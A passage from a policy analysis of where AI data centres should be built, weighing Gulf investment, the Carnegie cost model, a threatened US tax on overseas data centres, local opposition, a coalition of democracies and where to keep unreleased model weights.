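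Emirati assets in the United States should help deter Abu Dhabi from seizing an American data centre, because Washington could freeze them in response. But if the Emirates already had more than $1 trillion there before the 2025 pledge, they already stood to lose several times the likely cost of the whole 5-gigawatt campus. Further investment adds less to that deterrent than the size of the pledge suggests.

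Holding assets abroad also does not always restrain a government. Iran had about $12 billion within American reach when militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. President Carter froze the money ten days later, and its release became part of the settlement that freed the hostages. The assets helped to end the crisis, but only after 14 months, which would be a long time for an AI company to be without its chips.

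How much ownership discourages theft depends on whether the theft would be detected. MGX's stake in Anthropic was worth at least $20 billion after the first day of trading, so MGX would lose at least $2 billion if the theft of a model cut Anthropic's value by a tenth. That gives Abu Dhabi a reason to guard Anthropic's secrets. The reason is stronger than it would be in most countries because the UAE's national security adviser also controls the country's leading AI company. But an undetected theft would not affect the share price, and a security service might value a copy of the model at far more than $2 billion.

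Ownership is weaker protection against smuggling and renting. An Emirati shareholder in OpenAI might prefer that China had fewer chips, but the manager of a data centre in Abu Dhabi still needs to rent out space, and owning shares does not help anyone recognise a false customer. Emirati investment in Texas could pay for a backup beyond the range of Iranian missiles, but it would not protect the buildings in Abu Dhabi.

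The investor also gains influence. A fund with less than 5% of a large company cannot dictate its decisions, but managers listen to a fund whose money they expect to need again. A stock market listing should weaken that influence over Anthropic, because the company can now raise money from public investors. The influence on government may last longer, because an administration that has announced $1.4 trillion of investment as an achievement has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the country that promised it.

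Such ties can also become a liability when a different party takes power in Washington. Before the November elections, Democratic members of Congress said they would investigate whether the Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial had influenced chip approvals. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Soliman expects the cooperation to survive a change in Congress, but an investigation could still make it harder to renew G42's exemption in April.

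Conditions on conduct would do more for security than conditions on the amount invested. Lawfare suggests that Washington could limit Gulf investment in Chinese AI and also require Gulf governments to replace some Chinese cloud services. In 2024 an investment arm of Saudi Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. In 2025 the Emirati government's online services ran on Tencent's cloud. The hosts would have to give something up to end such arrangements, and outsiders could check compliance more easily than they could check whether $1.4 trillion had arrived.

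Lawfare also proposes that Gulf funds pay for American cloud companies to build in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft planned to do in Kenya. That could win customers who might otherwise choose a Chinese supplier. But the American company would have another foreign data centre to protect, and would need to stay on good terms with both the host government and the Gulf investor.

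## Building at home, among allies or wherever is fastest

Conditions on chips and money matter only once a company has decided to build abroad. The most detailed public model of data centre costs suggests this decision depends mainly on where the company can get its chips running soonest. Governments that want data centres in particular countries therefore have to speed up construction there or make the faster places less attractive.

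### What the Carnegie model measures

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They assumed that the owner was a large cloud company that paid with its own cash and installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

For each country, the model subtracts construction, equipment, running costs and taxes from what the owner could earn by renting out the chips. Rents start at $10 an hour for each GB200, a Blackwell product, with 70% of the chips in use, and fall as newer chips come out. The owner replaces the chips every four years. After twelve years, the model values the remaining business at eight times its average yearly earnings. It discounts future sums by about 6% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less today. The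 total, called the life-cycle value, is roughly $10 billion for the American site.

The authors then changed one assumption at a time to see how much value the American site would lose.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million, which the authors round to $550 million |
| Doubled electricity prices | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
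| Loss of the usual state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

In the model, a year's delay cuts a project's value by about 5.5%, close to the effect of discounting alone. At 6% a year, postponing every payment and every cost by twelve months would cut it by 5.7%. A company that borrows at a higher rate would lose more. So would a developer whose next AI model arrives after a competitor's, because the 5.5% estimate counts only rent.

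Time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running, is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. American developers often avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. In January 2025, the operator of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas got a permit for ten gas turbines eleven days after applying.

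### How far to trust the numbers

The two-month gap between the Emirates and the United States is too small to be strong evidence about which country builds faster. The American figure comes from 20 projects, which took an average of 13 months with their own power and 25 months with a grid connection. The paper raises these to 18 and 30 months, partly to allow for longer queues, and then averages them. The Emirati figure relies heavily on a forecast for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. The paper reports only moderate to low confidence in its estimates for countries other than the United States.

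The model's timeline also leaves out the site search and the early planning and permits, the stages when angry residents are most likely to stop a project. Developers reduce this risk by pursuing several sites at once, but the model probably understates how much local opposition slows American construction.

The model's most important simplification is that a chip earns the same rent everywhere. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Google's and Amazon's clouds charged for older Nvidia chips, prices in most countries were within 10% of one another, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue increases a site's value by about 8.5%, so at that ratio the Korean premium would add nearly 40%, far more than the country loses through slow construction. The prices were for inference only and may not last. Even so, demand can matter more than speed, and the model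 is better at comparing countries' costs than at predicting where companies will build.

### How large a tax would have to be

Suppose a company can build in the United States or abroad, and a dispute over a grid connection delays the American project by a year. A tax on the foreign site has to offset the cost of that delay, plus any advantage the foreign country already had, to keep the company in the United States.

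Before the war, the Emirates were 3.5% ahead of the United States, or about $350 million on a $10 billion site. Adding $550 million for the delay gives $900 million. The table shows the same calculation for the other countries, using the model's ranking.

| Alternative to the American site | Tax needed if the American site is on time | Tax needed if it is a year late |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $350 million | About $900 million |
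| Finland, Canada or India | None | Up to $550 million |
| France, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Germany | None | None |

If the site cost $3 billion to build and equip, as the cost of Stargate UAE implies, a $900 million tax would be 30% of that cost. A gigawatt campus would need a tax of about $9 billion. In Carnegie's short-war scenario, the tax needed on the Emirati site falls to about $380 million, and in a prolonged war the company would stay in the United States without any tax.

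The bottom row looks odd because American companies do build in France, Britain and Germany. They build there for reasons the model leaves out, such as nearby customers and laws on where data may be stored. A tax would make those sites less profitable without moving all their work to the United States, since a customer that has to keep its data in Germany cannot use a data centre in Ohio.

The calculation also assumes that an American site will eventually open. If a company cannot find one, it still gains by building abroad as long as the tax is less than the whole value of the foreign project. A tax of $900 million would then raise money for the Treasury but bring no computing power back to the United States.

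### Keeping data centres at home

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told reporters that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no rate or starting date and said he had not yet told his officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He singled out Finland, where Google had announced it would invest €13 billion over two years.

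There is a good security argument for building at home. No foreign government can seize a data centre in Texas, cut off its electricity or order its staff to hand over data, and few enemies can reach it with missiles. According to WFTV, Trump compared the issue to the loss of chip manufacturing to other countries, which he called "very destructive to our country". Dependence on other countries is easier to avoid than to undo after companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

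Trump himself gave a different explanation, saying that "China will take all of them", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. But if Google stayed out of a country, a local operator could buy many of the same chips. BIS named Malaysia and four other countries for diversion risk, but it lets American companies import chips there without a licence because it trusts them more than local companies. A tax that drove out the American companies would leave more of the chips with operators that BIS trusts less.

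#### Whether a president can impose it

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. A tariff would not work either, because a building in Finland is not an import, as IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the president cannot use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Trump has not named another law that would allow the charge, and from January he would need a Congress controlled by Democrats to approve it.

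Export controls are a more plausible route. BIS could require American companies to get a licence for every large shipment of chips to their own sites abroad, and then deny the licences. That would reverse much of the administration's recent policy, which has exempted eight American companies from licensing in the Emirates and promoted American AI packages to foreign governments.

A tax would also need to define "building" carefully. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* notes that Trump did not say whether the tax would cover data centres that American companies only lease. In Australia, companies that rent out space own 87% of data centre capacity. If the tax exempted leases, American companies could avoid it by leasing space instead of building, but they would then have less control over who enters and who maintains the equipment.

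#### Whether Americans will accept the buildings

Many Americans oppose the data centres that Trump wants to keep in the United States. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed an AI data centre in their area. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Voters supported limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Two days before Trump spoke, Loudoun County in Virginia, a centre of the industry, paused final decisions on some applications for up to a year.

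There are now more than 500 local moratoriums on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. A moratorium does not always stop construction, because the developer can often build in another county. But each one leaves developers fewer sites and lets the remaining counties demand more from them.

Trump says communities should bargain with the companies, which can afford to pay. New York State has recommended that municipalities ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt, which would be $100 million for the site in the Carnegie model. A three-month delay would cost that site $178 million, so the payment would be worthwhile if it avoided about two months of delay. Money is less likely to persuade people who object to noise, water use or AI itself.

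Congress may help with the power supply. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which the House still has to consider. But AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could worsen the shortage of large transformers. Imports met 71% of American demand for them in 2023. A government that wants companies to build at home would help them more by getting transformers delivered than by taxing data centres in Finland.

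### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would spread construction among the United States and other democracies because they doubt that one country can supply enough power, land and public consent. Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, while the American grid can generate about 1,250 gigawatts. China produces nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, but the democracies together produce more than China if India is included.

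Each ally would contribute something different, such as Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine or Norwegian capital. The coalition would be a loose network whose members review one another's investments faster and work together on minerals and AI safety. Members could also get better access to American chips. The paper cites the AI Diffusion Rule as one model for this, but favours negotiating the terms with allies. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary on technology policy while the Biden administration was preparing that rule.

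The political argument is that whoever hosts computing power will influence how people use it. Autocracies could use AI for surveillance and to replace workers and soldiers who might otherwise resist them. Autocracies also tend to hide accidents. Proponents argue that a comfortable democratic lead would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. They say they want to shift the balance between countries rather than speed up construction everywhere.

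Their main recommendations, however, are ways to build faster. Governments would fast-track projects that bring clean power or pay for grid upgrades, and charge fees to clear speculative requests out of the queue. According to people in the industry, two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay. If chips are the bottleneck, such reforms would mainly move data centres between countries, because a chip that goes to Canada cannot go to Abu Dhabi. If power is the bottleneck, they would increase the total amount built.

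Speed is also the coalition's weak point. Finland and Canada do well in the model, but Britain, South Korea and Germany are among the slowest of the ten countries. A 720-megawatt campus planned in Northumberland, in northern England, is not due to be fully running until 2036, nine years after the project's start. A company that chose Northumberland over Texas or Abu Dhabi out of loyalty to democracy would fall far behind its competitors. The plan therefore depends on reforms that these governments have found difficult for years.

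Voters in allied countries may be no more welcoming of data centres than American voters. A proposed data centre in rural Queensland, with Anthropic as the main tenant, drew almost 600 public submissions, and only two supported it outright, according to Reuters reporting cited by Information Age. Spreading data centres across more places could reduce the burden on each community, as Carnegie suggests, but it could also provoke similar disputes in more communities.

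Trump's threat makes the allies' position harder. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, responded that American companies had good reason to keep spare capacity outside the United States. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, was more pessimistic. If one press conference in Washington could cast doubt on Australia's AI projects, he said, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." A coalition needs its members to believe that American companies will still be allowed to serve them in ten years.

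### A large role for the Gulf

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them, while Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute would give the Gulf states a much larger part. After Iran hit Amazon's data centres, some in Washington proposed moving AI work out of the region. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) argues against this. Iran wanted to make investors hesitate, but Soliman judges in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026) that it failed.

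The main reasons to build in the Gulf are its energy, its capital and governments that can make quick decisions. The region is also within reach of customers in Europe, Africa and South Asia. CSIS describes the Gulf states as increasingly indispensable to the growth of AI because permits and grids are holding back construction in the United States. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and CSIS cites a projection that this share will triple by 2028.

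There is also a strategic argument for building in the Gulf. A December 2025 paper from the Middle East Institute proposes tying the Gulf states into American technology networks, so that American companies can sell computing power from there to countries that cannot build enough of their own. Under this plan, the United States would have more influence over those countries than if they bought from Chinese suppliers, a benefit that an extra data centre in Texas could not provide.

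Soliman sees American indecision as a bigger problem than the Gulf's own risks. At a conference in May, Soliman said unclear chip rules could slow investment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). The complaint was fair at the time, but the July rule for the Emirates removed some of the uncertainty, though G42 still does not know what will happen to its approval in April.

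But the Gulf generates too little electricity to take the place of the United States. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than the Gulf's entire output in 2023. The region could still power a single large campus. The 5-gigawatt site planned for Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, roughly 5% of what the region generated in 2023.

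The economic advantage is also modest. In the Carnegie model, the Emirates' 3.5% lead disappears if American projects speed up by nine months, and a small change in demand would outweigh it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI also found no large cost advantage over the United States. Gulf sites do not solve network delay for customers in East Asia or satisfy countries that require data to stay within their borders.

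LCRS Politica's *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* also objects that every chip sold to a Gulf company is one an American company cannot buy, and that cheap Gulf energy would pressure every American developer to follow the first one there. The claim about chips holds when chips are scarcer than power. If American companies have chips waiting for electricity, as Microsoft's chief executive has suggested, the United States loses much less by sending some to Abu Dhabi. American developers can also rent the Gulf's chips, although they then have the problems of a tenant.

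Soliman's argument is strongest for data centres that serve the region and its neighbours. It is weaker for a training campus, which gains nothing from being near customers and would lose more if war returned.

### Dividing the work

CNAS would reserve frontier training for the United States and its closest allies. This would let Washington learn first what the most capable models can do and protect them better. American suppliers would provide other partners with useful AI services and less powerful clusters, giving them less reason to build frontier clusters of their own.

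Among the allies, CNAS would start with Australia and Britain, which already share submarine and other military technology with the United States under the AUKUS pact. It hopes that they can relieve American power shortages. Carnegie's build times make this doubtful for Britain, which is a trusted ally but where a typical project takes ten months longer than in the United States.

The division avoids two mistakes in the other plans: treating a small site in Malaysia that answers customers' questions like a campus holding unreleased models, and assuming that a political ally is a safe place for everything. Brookings would also sort data centres by the work they do, but has not yet said which work should go where.

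#### When less powerful stops being less powerful

A limit on partners' computing power has to change as technology improves. CNAS cites research showing that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute used for today's best model could train an equally good one in about 27 months without adding chips. The United States would have better models by then, so the limit preserves a lead of a little over two years but does not permanently keep a partner from gaining any particular capability.

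The Gulf deals are already hard to fit into the scheme. CNAS supports secure data centres there as long as the Gulf states do not overtake the United States. But the largest cluster that Epoch AI tracked in March 2026 drew about 1 gigawatt, and the planned Abu Dhabi campus would draw 5. Even if most of the campus served customers, it would have room for a training cluster larger than any at the start of 2026. The operator could also switch chips from serving customers to training by changing only the software.

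#### Research that looks like customer service

Training and inference overlap. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, scoring the attempts and training on the best ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can run on many separate clusters that send their results to a central site. Developers also run unreleased models to test them and to help with research.

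For this reason, Brookings counts inference for research as part of frontier development. That is sensible, because a rule that banned only training abroad would still let a company do much of a model's development there. But inference for research and inference for customers use the same machines and may look alike from outside. An inspector who counts chips and reads the electricity meter cannot tell whether a cluster is generating code for a bank or for the developer's next model. The developer does know, so any such rule would need the developer to keep honest records and someone with access to check them.

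It may be easier to divide the work by which weights are in the building.

| Work | Weights on site | Where a strict division would put it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Unreleased | United States and closest allies |
| Research with unreleased models | Unreleased | United States and closest allies |
| Serving the newest released model | Very valuable, though already on sale | The hard case |
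| Serving older or smaller models | Less valuable | Most countries, with good security |
| Serving models with public weights | Already public | Any country that may have the chips |

#### The newest models

The middle row is hard because a company that trains only in Texas but serves its best model from Abu Dhabi puts the weights within the host country's reach on the day of release. Separating training from serving then protects the company's lead only while it keeps a new model to itself. If it does so for four months, a thief in Abu Dhabi gets the model four months later than a thief in Texas would.

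A developer could keep its newest model weights at home and answer foreign customers over the network. A round trip between Dubai and Virginia takes a tenth of a second, so even a program that made 300 requests one after another would lose only 30 seconds, which hardly matters in a task that takes an hour. Spoken conversation and robot control need faster answers, but smaller models on local machines could handle many of these uses. For most other work, delay is a weaker technical reason to put the newest weights abroad than the industry suggests.

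No American rule currently requires developers to keep their best models at home, and a developer that did so voluntarily might lose foreign customers to a competitor that did not. Developers would therefore need a common rule. A tax on data centres would be a poor substitute because it would fall equally on sites that hold unreleased models and sites that run public ones.

Laws that keep data in a country are harder to get around than delay. Suppose a ministry in Riyadh wants the newest American model but cannot legally send its records abroad. Either the model's weights must enter Saudi Arabia or the records must leave. CNAS recommends technology that keeps data private during processing, which might persuade the ministry to let its records leave. The ministry would then have to trust Washington not to cut off the service.
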